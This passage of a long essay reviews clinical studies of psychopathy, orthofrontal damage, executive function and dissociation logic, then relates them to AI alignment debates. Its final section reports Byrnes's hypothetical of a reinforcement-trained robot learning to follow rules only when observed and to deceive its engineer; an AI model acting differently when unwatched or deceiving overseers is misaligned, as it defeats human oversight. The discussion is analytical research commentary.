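The patients may instead have trouble adjusting when circumstances change. Edmund Rolls proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex corrects what a person has learned when it stops being true. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes how Rolls's group tested this. Patients learned that touching one picture on a screen brought a reward and touching another brought a punishment, and then the researchers swapped the two without warning. Patients with orbitofrontal damage made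 more errors after the swap than other patients. Those who did worst also behaved most inappropriately, according to their carers.

The gambling task contains a hidden reversal of this kind, because the bad decks look better until the heavy penalties arrive. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* points out that deck B brings nine gains for every loss, so a player could easily keep preferring it. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the penalties came early, people with vmPFC damage played normally. That result is hard to explain by a general blindness to the future, but it fits a slowness to give up something that used to work.

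### J.S. and C.L.A.

Blair and Cipolotti's patient J.S. had acquired sociopathy but no trouble with reversals, which is evidence against the idea that such trouble causes the condition. He was a 56-year-old electrical engineer whom a relative described as quiet, rather withdrawn and never aggressive. In 1996 he suffered a head injury that damaged the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and probably the left amygdala. In hospital he wounded a member of staff, threw furniture at people, and pushed a patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He never regretted hitting the nurses, and said they had been too slow.

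Blair and Cipolotti compared J.S. with C.L.A., a man with severe executive problems who behaved normally, and with ten prisoners, five of whom had psychopathy. Besides the gambling task, everyone played a card game with a single pack. The cards win at first, then lose more and more often, so the player has to decide when to stop. The figures for prisoners are averages.

| Measure | J.S. | C.L.A. | Prisoners with psychopathy | Other prisoners |
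|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards drawn from decks A and B, out of 100 | 24 | 95 | 38 | 32 |
| Cards played in the one-pack game, out of 100 | 15 | 29 | 91 | 49 |
| Anger recognised in stories, out of 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Offensive behaviour noticed in stories, out of 11 | 1 | 11 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Seriousness of broken conventions, out of 90 | 84 | 26 | 80 | 30 |

J.S. terrified people but played the gambling task sensibly, while C.L.A. behaved decently but played poorly, taking 82 of his 100 cards from deck B. Poor play is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for treating others badly. J.S.'s result on the one-pack task is less convincing. He stopped after his first couple of losses, but this may have been out of frustration rather than prudence, since frustration had also led him to abandon the card sorting test.

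J.S. was good at working out what other people think, and correctly explained all 24 stories in a test of this ability. He also recognised when a character would be happy or sad, but he said that characters in annoying or embarrassing situations would feel nothing, or "confusion". Angry faces and pictures of weapons barely made him sweat, though a loud clap did. Blair and Cipolotti suggest that people normally hold back from offensive acts because they expect others to be angry, and that J.S. had lost this expectation or could no longer use it. That would explain why he failed to see when behaviour was likely to anger people. It doesn't explain the wheelchair incident, since he could hear the woman screaming.

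J.S.'s intelligence was not clearly intact. His IQ was 98 for verbal and 92 for non-verbal ability, but a reading test suggested that it had been about 123 before the injury. He also failed several executive tests. But C.L.A. had a similar IQ and failed the same tests, so neither problem is enough to explain J.S.'s conduct.

A study of 35 surgical patients supports the same view. Hornak, Bramham and colleagues, in *Changes in emotion after circumscribed surgical lesions*, found that people who had lost orbitofrontal tissue on both sides behaved worse socially and felt emotions differently. People with damage to the outer upper part of the frontal lobes, which matters more for executive tasks, showed no such changes. The published behaviour scores exaggerate the contrast because they come from the 12 questions that best separated these two groups. The study also had only six patients with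 damage on both sides.

### Executive function in antisocial people

Researchers have used larger studies to test whether people who behave badly tend to have poor executive function. *A meta-analytic review of the relation between antisocial behavior and neuropsychological measures* (Morgan and Lilienfeld, 2000) combined 39 studies with 4,589 participants in total. Antisocial groups scored 0.62 standard deviations worse than comparison groups on executive tests, which puts the average antisocial person at about the 27th percentile of the comparison group.

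For psychopathy alone, the gap was only 0.25 standard deviations, which puts the average person with psychopathy at about the 40th percentile of the comparison group. Some of the difference may be due to the choice of comparison group, since studies of psychopathy mostly compared prisoners with other prisoners, while studies of crime and delinquency more often used people with no criminal record. The problem also may not be specific to executive function. Antisocial groups were about as far behind on the easy version of the trail making test, which only involves joining numbers in order (0.34 standard deviations), as on the version that requires switching (0.33).

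Jansen and Franse (2024), in *Executive functioning in antisocial behavior*, updated the general estimate with 133 newer studies and found a gap of 0.42. When the comparison group had the same psychiatric diagnosis as the antisocial group, the gap shrank to 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Poor executive scores may therefore reflect conditions such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and have little to do with antisocial behaviour itself. But most of the matched comparisons involved young people with ADHD, so this may not be true of adults.

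The best recent estimate of the executive function deficit in psychopathy is 0.23 standard deviations, almost the same as the estimate from 2000. It comes from *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, 2024), which combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants. The deficit was largest for planning (0.50), but small studies with striking results probably inflated that figure. Impulsive and antisocial traits were associated with worse performance (0.25), while interpersonal and emotional traits made almost no difference (0.06). This contrast depends partly on questionnaires that count boldness as a psychopathic trait. In studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist or similar measures, the deficits were 0.23 for the impulsive and antisocial traits (Factor 2) and 0.18 for the interpersonal and emotional traits (Factor 1).

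Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, separated the traits further, into four groups, in 811 American prisoners. The more charming and manipulative men did better at verbal fluency, explaining proverbs, and naming colours while ignoring conflicting words. Men with more antisocial histories did worse at explaining proverbs and naming colours. Coldness was not reliably related to any of the scores. All these links were weak, and the four groups of traits and age together explained less than 7% of the variation on any test.

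Poor executive function may help to explain why many people with psychopathy manage their own lives badly, but it does much less to explain why they are callous. The findings on empathy are similar. Campos and Pasion found that antisocial groups had more trouble understanding other people's feelings, while people high in psychopathy were less moved by them.

### Narrow attention

The American psychologist Joseph Newman attributed psychopathy to a more specific failure of capability. People pursuing a goal normally still notice other things that matter, as when a driver hurrying to work sees a child at the kerb. Newman argued that people with psychopathy miss such information once they have fixed on a goal, even when it should make them stop.

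Newman tested this with the one-pack game, which he and two colleagues published in 1987. In their version, nine of the first ten cards win, eight of the next ten, and so on until the last ten all lose. If each card wins or loses one token, a player is 20 tokens ahead after 40 or 50 cards and 10 behind after 100. Offenders with psychopathy kept playing too long. They did so again in a later study by Blair and Cipolotti, where three of the five lost every token. But when Newman's group displayed the results and made players wait five seconds after each card, the offenders with psychopathy stopped about as early as the others. They could evidently work out that they were losing, but did not do so unless something interrupted them.

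Fear showed a similar pattern. In 2010 Newman's group warned prisoners that letters of a certain colour might come with an electric shock, and measured their fear by how strongly they blinked at sudden noises. When the task was to watch the colour, prisoners with psychopathy showed as much fear as the others. When the task directed their attention to something else, they showed less. If they were simply fearless, they should not have been afraid in either condition.

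This account doesn't easily explain callousness towards people who are the focus of attention. A swindler watches the victim closely, and the sex offender whom Cardinale and Marsh quote knew that his victims were afraid. Attention also depends partly on what a person cares about, as when parents sleep through traffic but wake at their own baby's cry. People with psychopathy may overlook other people's distress because it doesn't matter to them, in which case narrow attention would be an effect of callousness rather than its cause.

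### Unfair offers

The simplest alternative is that all these people feel too little. The vmPFC patients' readiness to push a man off a footbridge fits this, but their behaviour in the ultimatum game does not. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, explain that someone who wanted only money should accept any offer, but most people refuse offers below about a third of the total because they consider them unfair.

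In 2007, Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that seven people with vmPFC damage refused more unfair offers than other people did. The patients gave up money to punish a stranger, which is neither selfish nor unemotional. If anger at unfairness makes people refuse, patients with blunted emotions should accept more of these offers. But their anger and their willingness to hurt their own interests seem to have survived when other feelings had weakened. J.S. likewise lost his temper constantly, although he could not recognise anger in others.

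A later Italian study suggests another explanation. People with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers unusually often when they were told an amount they would receive later, but not when the cash was in front of them. Money they could not see may have meant too little to them to outweigh the insult. Undervaluing imagined outcomes could also explain their answers to moral dilemmas, where the man on the bridge exists only in a description, though nobody has shown that one deficit causes both patterns.

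Studies of psychopathy have produced conflicting results. In 2010, Koenigs and Newman's group found that prisoners with psychopathy and low anxiety refused unfair offers unusually often, much like the vmPFC patients. A Japanese study of students published the same year found that those with more psychopathic traits accepted more unfair offers.

### Does psychopathy show that morality rests on feeling?

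Philosophers have used these findings to argue about the source of morality. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotion, while rationalists hold that it depends on reason. A person who reasoned normally but felt little for others and could not make proper moral judgements would be evidence for sentimentalism.

Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that people with psychopathy seem about as rational as other people but lack the normal emotional response to suffering. He drew on Blair's finding that they could not tell moral rules from conventions, although autistic children, who often struggle to work out what others are thinking, could. Jesse Prinz goes further, arguing that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes, so a person with psychopathy who calls murder wrong is only repeating what other people say.

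Jeanette Kennett replied that people with psychopathy do not reason normally, because they drop long-term plans on a whim and fail to treat the future, even their own, as a reason to act. She also argued that autism counts against explaining their immorality by a lack of empathy, since many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but are conscientious about doing what is right. Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that people with psychopathy are bad at matching means to ends, citing Newman's work on attention and on such people's failure to change course when they are losing. If she is right, their immorality could come from defective reason, as a rationalist would expect.

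The sentimentalists' main evidence from psychopathy is weak. Blair's original study had only ten offenders with psychopathy, and Aharoni's larger one did not confirm its result. The patients J.S. and C.L.A. provide better evidence. Both had severe executive problems, but only J.S., who had weak emotional reactions, treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs. Even this comparison is imperfect, because C.L.A. scored only 5 out of 20 at recognising sad faces but still told the two kinds of rule apart. Another patient, EVR, also reasoned well about moral dilemmas after his emotions had faded. Feeling may be more important for learning to make moral judgements than for making them later, which would be a weaker claim than Prinz's.

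The rationalists can explain imprudence but not callousness. If defective reasoning made people callous, the most callous of Rodriguez's prisoners should have reasoned worst, but they did not. C.L.A. also planned badly and gambled recklessly without mistreating anyone.

Kennett and Maibom could answer that executive tests don't measure practical reason, because the person taking them never has to decide what is worth doing. This is a fair objection to the tests, but it raises a problem for the rationalist. If practical reason includes treating another person's pain as a reason to stop, people with psychopathy do lack it, but then "lacking practical reason" just means not caring. If practical reason is only the ability to pursue one's own aims effectively, some callous people are very good at it.

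In 2017, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued that both sides had relied on poor data, citing small or unrepresentative studies selectively and treating mixed results as settled. They were right about the test of moral rules and conventions. Small samples are less of a problem for executive function and empathy, where researchers have now pooled data from thousands of people, but the pooled differences are too small to support either argument. By Burghart's estimate, a person high in psychopathy would do worse on executive tests than someone from the comparison group about 56% of the time. By Campos and Pasion's estimate, they would have less affective empathy about 61% of the time. To show that morality requires reason, or that it requires feeling, philosophers need people who almost entirely lack that capacity, but the average person with psychopathy has both.

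## What can such cases prove about separate parts of the mind?

Neuropsychologists often argue from one or two unusual patients rather than from group averages. If a patient has lost one ability but kept a related one, they may conclude that the mind has a separate part for each. The same reasoning underlies the claim that values are separate from intelligence because EVR or B.W. had ordinary test scores but behaved badly.

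### H.M. and K.F.

The philosopher Martin Davies illustrates this reasoning in *Double Dissociation* (2010) with two patients who had memory problems. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M., who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could repeat six digits in order but could not store new events. This fitted the theory, because long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs plus something extra, which H.M. had lost.

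K.F. had the opposite problem after a head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, but his ability to learn new material was normal. When Tim Shallice first heard about K.F., he said this combination was theoretically impossible. The case shifted support towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store.

K.F. showed the reverse of H.M.'s memory impairment, but EVR's case has no such counterpart. His history shows that intelligence is not enough for good conduct, but not that good conduct is possible without it. It therefore fits the view that decent conduct needs everything that intelligence tests measure, plus something extra.

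The reasoning also depends on three assumptions that Davies lists: the mind consists of partly independent components, healthy people all have the same ones, and damage removes components without adding new ones or reorganising the rest. Injuries in adulthood fit these assumptions best. An infant's brain develops around its injury, and most people with psychopathy have no known injury. K.M.'s improvement after surgery suggests that even in adults, damage can do more than remove components.

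Even two opposite cases do not prove that two abilities are separate. Nick Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone trying to understand digestion from allergies alone. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse. The body digests both foods with a single system, and only some late chemical details differ, but someone who knew only about the allergies would naturally conclude that each food has its own system. Davies accepts that other explanations are always possible. He thinks neuropsychologists, like other scientists, look for the best explanation of the evidence, and that such cases can make one theory more likely than another without proving it.

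### Harder tasks, easy tests and striking patients

One ability may fail before another simply because it is harder. Shallice (1988) gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which does not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words. Treating people well for years, without anyone else setting the goals, may be harder than solving puzzles for an hour, so mild damage to some general capacity might ruin conduct before it affects puzzle-solving.

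Opposite cases do not always rule this out. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, describe two tasks that draw on the same resource, such as attention. Performance on the first task falls in proportion to the resource, while performance on the second barely changes until about 30% of the resource is gone and then drops steeply. A patient with 75% of the resource left does better on the second task, and a patient with 30% left does better on the first, even though the two differ only in the amount of damage.

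Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task. In this example, the patient with less damage does better on both. If each patient does better than the other on one task, a single resource can't explain the results, provided that having more of it never makes performance worse. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared people with Alzheimer's disease, who had worse memory, and people with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), who behaved more abnormally. The two diseases therefore don't differ only in how much general capacity they destroy.

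A single process can produce both single and double dissociations, so Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed a stricter test in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. They suggested looking for a "reversed association", in which two measures change in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Dementia roughly fits this pattern. Healthy people have better memory and better conduct than people with Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's have worse memory but better conduct than people with bvFTD.

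A reversed association is good evidence of at least two processes, but they need not be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij show this in *Beyond Existence* with a process *p* and a second process that always equals −*p*². Performance on a task that depends on their sum, *p* − *p*², improves as *p* rises to 0.5 and then gets worse, while performance on a task that depends only on *p* keeps improving. Performance on the two tasks therefore rises together at first and then moves in opposite directions, even though *p* completely determines the second process.

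A test can also be too easy to reveal a loss. Bates and colleagues point out that if healthy people almost never make a mistake, we can learn little from their scores about what happens when an ability declines. Intelligence tests mostly avoid this problem because they include hard items, and EVR's verbal score of 120 was well below the maximum. Tests of moral knowledge are more prone to it. Even three-year-olds can tell moral rules from conventions, so an adult could lose a good deal of moral understanding and still give the right answer. The evidence that these patients have normal intelligence is therefore better than the evidence that their moral knowledge is intact.

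The cut-off between "normal" and "impaired" can create a dissociation too. If it is 78, someone who scores 79 on one test and 77 on another counts as normal on the first and impaired on the second. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) reports computer simulations in which the usual criteria very often classed patients with equal deficits on two tasks as having a dissociation. These mistakes were much less common when the criteria also required the gap between the two scores to be unusual among healthy people. That requirement is difficult to apply to EVR, because there is no common scale for comparing a bankruptcy and two divorces with an IQ score.

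Published cases may also show an unusually clear split between conduct and intelligence. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, a review of patients who have trouble with numbers, notes that case studies often begin because someone noticed a striking problem. A man who neglects his family after a brain injury and has an IQ of 80 is less likely to become a well-known case than one with an IQ of 120. Choosing the patient with the highest score also favours people who happened to do well on the day of the test. Studies that chose people for their injuries found less dramatic contrasts between conduct and intelligence. The Vietnam veterans with frontal wounds were mostly just irritable, and not all of Anderson's patients with early damage had normal intelligence.

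Selection matters less when the aim is to refute a general claim. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) describes a theory that anyone who has trouble handling the sounds of speech must also have trouble reading made-up words. One patient, H.B., was severely impaired with sounds but read made-up words normally, which counts strongly against the theory however unusual H.B. was. In the same way, one well-documented intelligent person who mistreats others is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good conduct. Nickels and colleagues add that such a result must be repeatable, and that researchers need to check that the patient isn't getting by with a different strategy.

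### Kind people with low intelligence

Williams syndrome is one place to look for a counterpart to K.F. in moral conduct. It is a rare genetic condition that causes mild to moderate intellectual disability and makes people unusually friendly, even to strangers. In *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness*, Foti, Costanzo and colleagues (2024) gave six candies each to 17 people with the syndrome, whose average age was 22 and average IQ was 48, and let them share with someone who was not there. They gave away about as many candies as 20 ordinary six-year-olds of the same mental age. After watching an adult give candies away, the people with Williams syndrome gave more than before and the six-year-olds gave less.

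Other research that Foti and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. Parents describe people with Williams syndrome as very empathetic. When an experimenter pretended to have hurt a knee, children with the syndrome offered more comfort than ordinary children or children with Down syndrome. But they helped less than ordinary children when the experimenter asked for help folding up a toy tunnel, which takes more skill.

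The friendliness of people with Williams syndrome only partly matches moral conduct. According to *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques*, they are more willing than others of their age to approach people with untrustworthy faces, so some of their warmth may be a lack of caution. The extra generosity after watching an adult may have been imitation, since people with the syndrome readily imitate others.

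In a second game, 14 people with the syndrome could accept or refuse a division of treats between themselves and someone else. If they refused, neither got anything. Like ordinary six-year-olds, they refused when the other person would get more, but accepted when they would get more themselves. In several countries, ordinary children begin to refuse unfair advantages of this kind at about nine. A limited intellect therefore seems to be enough for sharing and comforting, but perhaps not for every kind of fairness.

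The evidence on Down syndrome is thinner. *Empathy and response to distress in children with Down syndrome* (2003) compared 30 children with Down syndrome, 22 children with other intellectual disabilities and 22 ordinary children. The children with Down syndrome looked more at a person in distress and offered more comfort than either other group. *How do Children with Intellectual Disabilities Empathize* notes that this was the only such study to match them with ordinary children at the same stage of development. Children with Down syndrome reach a given stage later, so they had probably had more years to learn how to comfort someone. Another study, which matched children by age instead, found that those with Down syndrome were less concerned by other people's distress than ordinary children. These results suggest that children with low intelligence can respond kindly, but briefly comforting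 someone is a small part of treating people well.

People with damage to the hippocampus are sometimes presented as the opposite of people with vmPFC damage. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues compared five men who had severe memory problems after brain inflammation with 11 healthy men. They used the scenarios that Koenigs's group had given to vmPFC patients. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting a man who is already dying. The men with hippocampal damage agreed to 33.8% of such sacrifices, and the healthy men to 65.0%.

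The patients' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, was also higher than the healthy men's in every kind of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips. Most of the patients said they relied on a gut feeling that harming anyone was wrong. The healthy men more often pictured the scene in detail and thought about the lives they would save. McCormick and colleagues suggest that patients who cannot vividly imagine the consequences base their judgments on their initial revulsion.

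This is a poor example of kindness with low intelligence, because the men's average scores on two reasoning tests were 13.8 and 13.2, where 10 is average. The study also measured judgement, not conduct, and a captain who lets the whole crew suffocate is not obviously kinder than one who shoots a dying man. McCormick and colleagues also cite evidence of reduced empathy after hippocampal damage.

It is also uncertain whether these patients are the opposite of Koenigs's. His vmPFC patients agreed to 70.5% of the sacrifices, only slightly more than McCormick's healthy men. Carl Craver's group found no unusual reluctance to cause harm in another set of patients with memory loss. McCormick and colleagues point out that Craver's group asked its patients what was acceptable rather than what they would do, and that those patients' damage may have extended beyond the hippocampus.

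Typical Alzheimer's disease remains a better match than any of these, since conduct usually declines much less than intellect.

### What a correlation of −0.07 means

Bates and colleagues argue that a gap between two scores is interesting only if the scores are normally correlated. For example, tiny feet would be surprising in a very tall person, but a dislike of jazz would not. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and intelligence is only −0.07. Squaring it gives 0.0049, so differences in one account for about 0.5% of the variation in the other.

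The same correlation can predict a person's IQ. For someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, the expected IQ is

100 + (−0.07 × 2 × 15) = 97.9

This is about two points below average, though individuals vary widely. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 44% of people at this level of psychopathy have an IQ above 100, and about 13% have one above 115, compared with 16% of the whole population. We should expect some people with psychopathy to be clever, so finding one is almost no new evidence about how the mind is built.

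A weak correlation does not prove that two things are separate either. Among people who can all see well, small differences in eyesight probably predict little about who drives best, but nobody could drive an ordinary car blind. Differences in intelligence might likewise explain little of the variation in callousness, even if everyone needs some minimum of intelligence to learn how to treat others. The evidence from Williams syndrome suggests that this minimum is low for simple kindness.

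Intelligent, callous people are also rare. If about 1.2% of adults have high levels of psychopathy and intelligence makes no difference, then only about 12 of every 1,000 highly intelligent people have such levels. The clinical cases show that intelligence and callousness can occur together, but not that they often do. Most people of average intelligence aren't callous either, so the fact that most intelligent people are decent is not evidence that intelligence made them so.

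### A missing part or a smaller weight?

Even when conduct fails and everything else seems normal, no separate part of the mind need be missing. Suppose a person decides whether to do a job by a simple rule:

work if weight × reward > effort

The weight is how much the person cares about whoever gets the reward. It is 1 for the person's own rewards and 0.6 for other people's. The reward is 10 and the effort is 4. An injury then lowers the weight on other people's rewards to 0.2 and changes nothing else.

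| Who gets the reward | Weight | Weight × reward | Effort | Does the person work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, before the injury | 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Someone else, before the injury | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| The person, after the injury | 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Someone else, after the injury | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | No |

The person still compares rewards with effort in the same way for everyone, and the injury has changed only one number in that comparison. Because the only visible change is that the person has stopped helping, an observer could conclude that the injury destroyed a part of the brain devoted to helping.

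Behaviour can also change more abruptly than the weight does. At this reward and effort, helping stops once the weight falls to 0.4. A fall from 0.6 to 0.41 would have no visible effect, but a further fall to 0.39 would end the helping. A family might think that someone's concern for them had vanished suddenly when it had been fading for years.

Varying the reward can help distinguish a small weight from a missing part. With a weight of 0.2, the person will help again if the reward is above 20, since 0.2 × 20 = 4. Someone who places no weight on others will never help, however large the reward. Lockwood's vmPFC patients still accepted many offers to work for a stranger, which looks more like a reduced weight than a missing part.

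Such behaviour could result from a reduced weight, but also from underestimating the reward. If the person still has a weight of 0.6 but estimates a reward of 10 as only 3, the result is 1.8, and again they will not help. A callous boy who does not look at a frightened child's eyes might care too little about the child's fear, or he might underestimate it. Lockwood's patients are less likely to have made this mistake, because they could see the reward on the screen.

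If the weight is what changes, then values are partly separate from intelligence, because the weight can change without making the person any worse at reasoning. But the weight affects behaviour only through abilities that the person also uses for selfish ends, such as judging rewards and planning.

### Losing, learning and developing values

People can mean at least three things when they call values and intelligence separable. They may mean that a person can lose good values but keep their intellect, or that a person can learn good values with little intellect. They may also mean that the two develop independently, so that a child's progress in one neither requires nor causes progress in the other.

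Brain injuries in adulthood provide the best evidence about losing values, though irritability like the Vietnam veterans' is not a loss of values. People with bvFTD lose more of their concern for others, but often lose much of their intellect too. Psychopathy provides little evidence about loss, because most people with it never had normal concern for others.

Williams syndrome and Down syndrome suggest that people with far below average intelligence can learn to share and comfort others. This doesn't show that people can learn good values without any intellect, because someone with a mental age of six can still talk, remember people and work out much of what they want.

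The clinical cases provide the least evidence about whether morality and intelligence develop independently. Children with early frontal damage often developed roughly normal intelligence but not normal conduct, so intellectual progress does not automatically bring moral progress. But many of them also had trouble with planning or practical reasoning, which might have made it harder to learn how to treat others. Kavish's group found a weak link between boys' test scores and their later psychopathic traits, but even a weak link does not support complete independence.

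An adult can also lose one ability and keep another, even if a child needs the first to learn the second. Adults who go deaf usually continue to speak, although children born deaf cannot pick up speech by listening to the people around them. Likewise, people with Alzheimer's disease still show consideration after losing much of their intellect, but they may have needed that intellect to learn to be considerate.

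## What do these cases imply about values and capabilities in AI systems?

An AI system that became very capable without caring about people would resemble the popular picture of a psychopath. Both researchers who expect such systems and those who don't have appealed to the human cases. Researchers can also run experiments on AI models that doctors couldn't run on patients, by deliberately changing how a model behaves and then checking what else has changed.

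### Two disputes about intelligent machines

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) presents it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He imagines a machine that wants only to count grains of sand. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to using it as evidence that AI is dangerous in practice, because that requires a stronger claim than that strange goals are conceivable.

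The clinical cases count against the idea that intelligence guarantees good values, but the best-known patients fit the orthogonality thesis less well than they seem to. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, much of which IQ tests don't measure. EVR had a high IQ but could not keep a job or choose a sensible investment, so he had also lost some intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Lockwood's patients fit the thesis better because they worked as willingly as other people for their own rewards but less willingly for a stranger's.

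The other dispute is about what happens when a system meets situations unlike those it was trained on. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that its capabilities will carry over better than its good behaviour, because training on many different tasks leads to the same accurate ways of thinking, but nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards what its makers want. Soares compares this with evolution, which gave people a sex drive because it spread their genes, but people invented condoms once they were clever enough. Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, reasoning that people write so much about their values that a model can learn them easily, and that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how independently AI systems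 will act and how closely people will supervise them.

Soares is not reassured when models answer moral questions just as well as other questions. The clinical cases support this view. EVR gave thoughtful answers to moral dilemmas, and several people with frontotemporal dementia could say that their behaviour was inappropriate but carried on with it. The cases provide no evidence for his larger prediction, though, because none of these patients became much more capable without a matching improvement in their values.

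### Approval Reward

The most detailed pessimistic use of the human cases is in Byrnes (2025), *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward based on how well it did. Byrnes thinks that the human brain learns partly in this way, with inborn rewards, such as for eating when hungry. One of these, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with is pleased, and bad when that person is upset. It also responds to imagined audiences, so a person can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. He suggests that some sociopaths arguably lack it.

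An AI trained by reinforcement learning would lack Approval Reward too, unless its programmers built it in, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to do that. Rewarding good behaviour would not have the same effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want the engineer to see it following them. It would then have no reason to follow them unobserved and some reason to deceive. In people, he argues, Approval Reward responds to thoughts and plans as well as actions, so an unkind plan can feel bad before anyone else could know about it.

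Byrnes concedes that this argument applies less clearly to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They learn mainly by imitating human writing, so they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI. But companies now train their leading language models further by reinforcement learning, so both parts of his argument are relevant to the systems people use.

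The clinical evidence for an inborn reward of this kind is suggestive at best. The two Iowa patients injured in infancy had attentive parents and well-adjusted siblings, which suggests that a good upbringing works only if the child's brain can respond to it. But nobody has shown that people with psychopathy completely lack Approval Reward, and most measured differences in their empathy are modest. The brain circuit that Byrnes proposes as the source of this reward is also hypothetical.

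Byrnes also thinks that approval helps people stick to long-term plans. Someone saving for a car feels proud of saving long before they get the car. If he is right, people without Approval Reward should often fail to follow their plans through, and many people with psychopathy do manage their lives badly. They are therefore a poor model for the AI that pessimists fear, which would be indifferent to people but very good at pursuing distant goals. But an AI might not need approval to plan, so poor planning in people with psychopathy is no reason to think an AI would be safe.

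### Hopeful readings of the same cases

Antisocial people score slightly lower than others on intelligence tests, but the correlation between psychopathy and IQ is far too weak to support much hope that greater intelligence brings better values, even if it held for minds far beyond the human range. With a correlation of −0.07, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would have an expected psychopathy score 0.7 standard deviations below average. If scores still varied as much as they do among people, about 0.3% of such minds would score at least two standard deviations above the human average for psychopathy, compared with 2.3% of people.

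There is also no good reason to extend the correlation that far. It was found in people, who have similar brains and long childhoods, and some of it may be due to causes such as poor schooling or head injuries that have no equivalent in a computer program. For the same reason, pessimists cannot assume that a superhuman machine would resemble a clever person with psychopathy.

Another hopeful argument is that callousness is rare. About 99 in 100 adults do not have high levels of psychopathy, so ordinary upbringing seems to produce reasonably considerate people, and perhaps ordinary human influence would do the same for a machine. But this depends on how much of the result is due to the child's brain. B.W. behaved far worse than the other children his parents were raising. Experience matters too, though, since programmes that coached parents in warmth and praise modestly reduced callousness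 in their children. Neither finding shows what the same experience would do to a system without a human brain.

Millidge's point about human data is stronger for language models, because they learn from the writing of millions of people. However, knowing what people value is only moral knowledge, and a model could have that knowledge without any tendency to act on it. The argument is more plausible because a model that learns to predict human writing also learns how people behave. Its training data describes both considerate people and swindlers, so its conduct depends heavily on which of them later training leads it to imitate.

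### Giving machines something to lose

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) think that machines need feelings of some kind, or at least a substitute for them. They argue that most work on artificial empathy deals with recognising emotions or acting out a sympathetic response, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. A machine built this way would have cognitive empathy without affective empathy, as psychopaths do in the standard account.

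*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, 2026) describes a remedy that Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man proposed in 2019. An AI would treat certain internal variables as its "health" or "integrity" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio, who studied EVR, told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

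Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version of this in a simulation. Two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. Only one of them, the possessor, has access to food, and it must choose between eating and passing the food to its partner. The possessor learns by reinforcement to keep its "drive", a measure of unmet need, as low as possible. In some versions its drive depends only on its own energy. In others it also depends on its partner's:

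drive = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

When the drive of the agent holding the food depended only on its own energy, it almost never shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no real difference. When Yoshida and Man added the partner's need to its drive, it shared often, even if it could not see when the partner was hungry. With both the added drive and the ability to observe the partner's energy, it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

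In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food across a row of five positions and work out its partner's state from a simulated emotional expression. The pair lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor could only read its partner's state, about 2,150 when the partner's need affected the possessor's drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 when both were true.

This illustrates why cognitive empathy alone may not make anyone kind. But the result follows almost directly from the formula, since the researchers put concern for the partner into it. The 0.5 plays the same role as the weight a person gives to other people's rewards. Like people with psychopathy, the possessors that never shared were vulnerable, since they could also run out of energy, so vulnerability alone did not produce concern.

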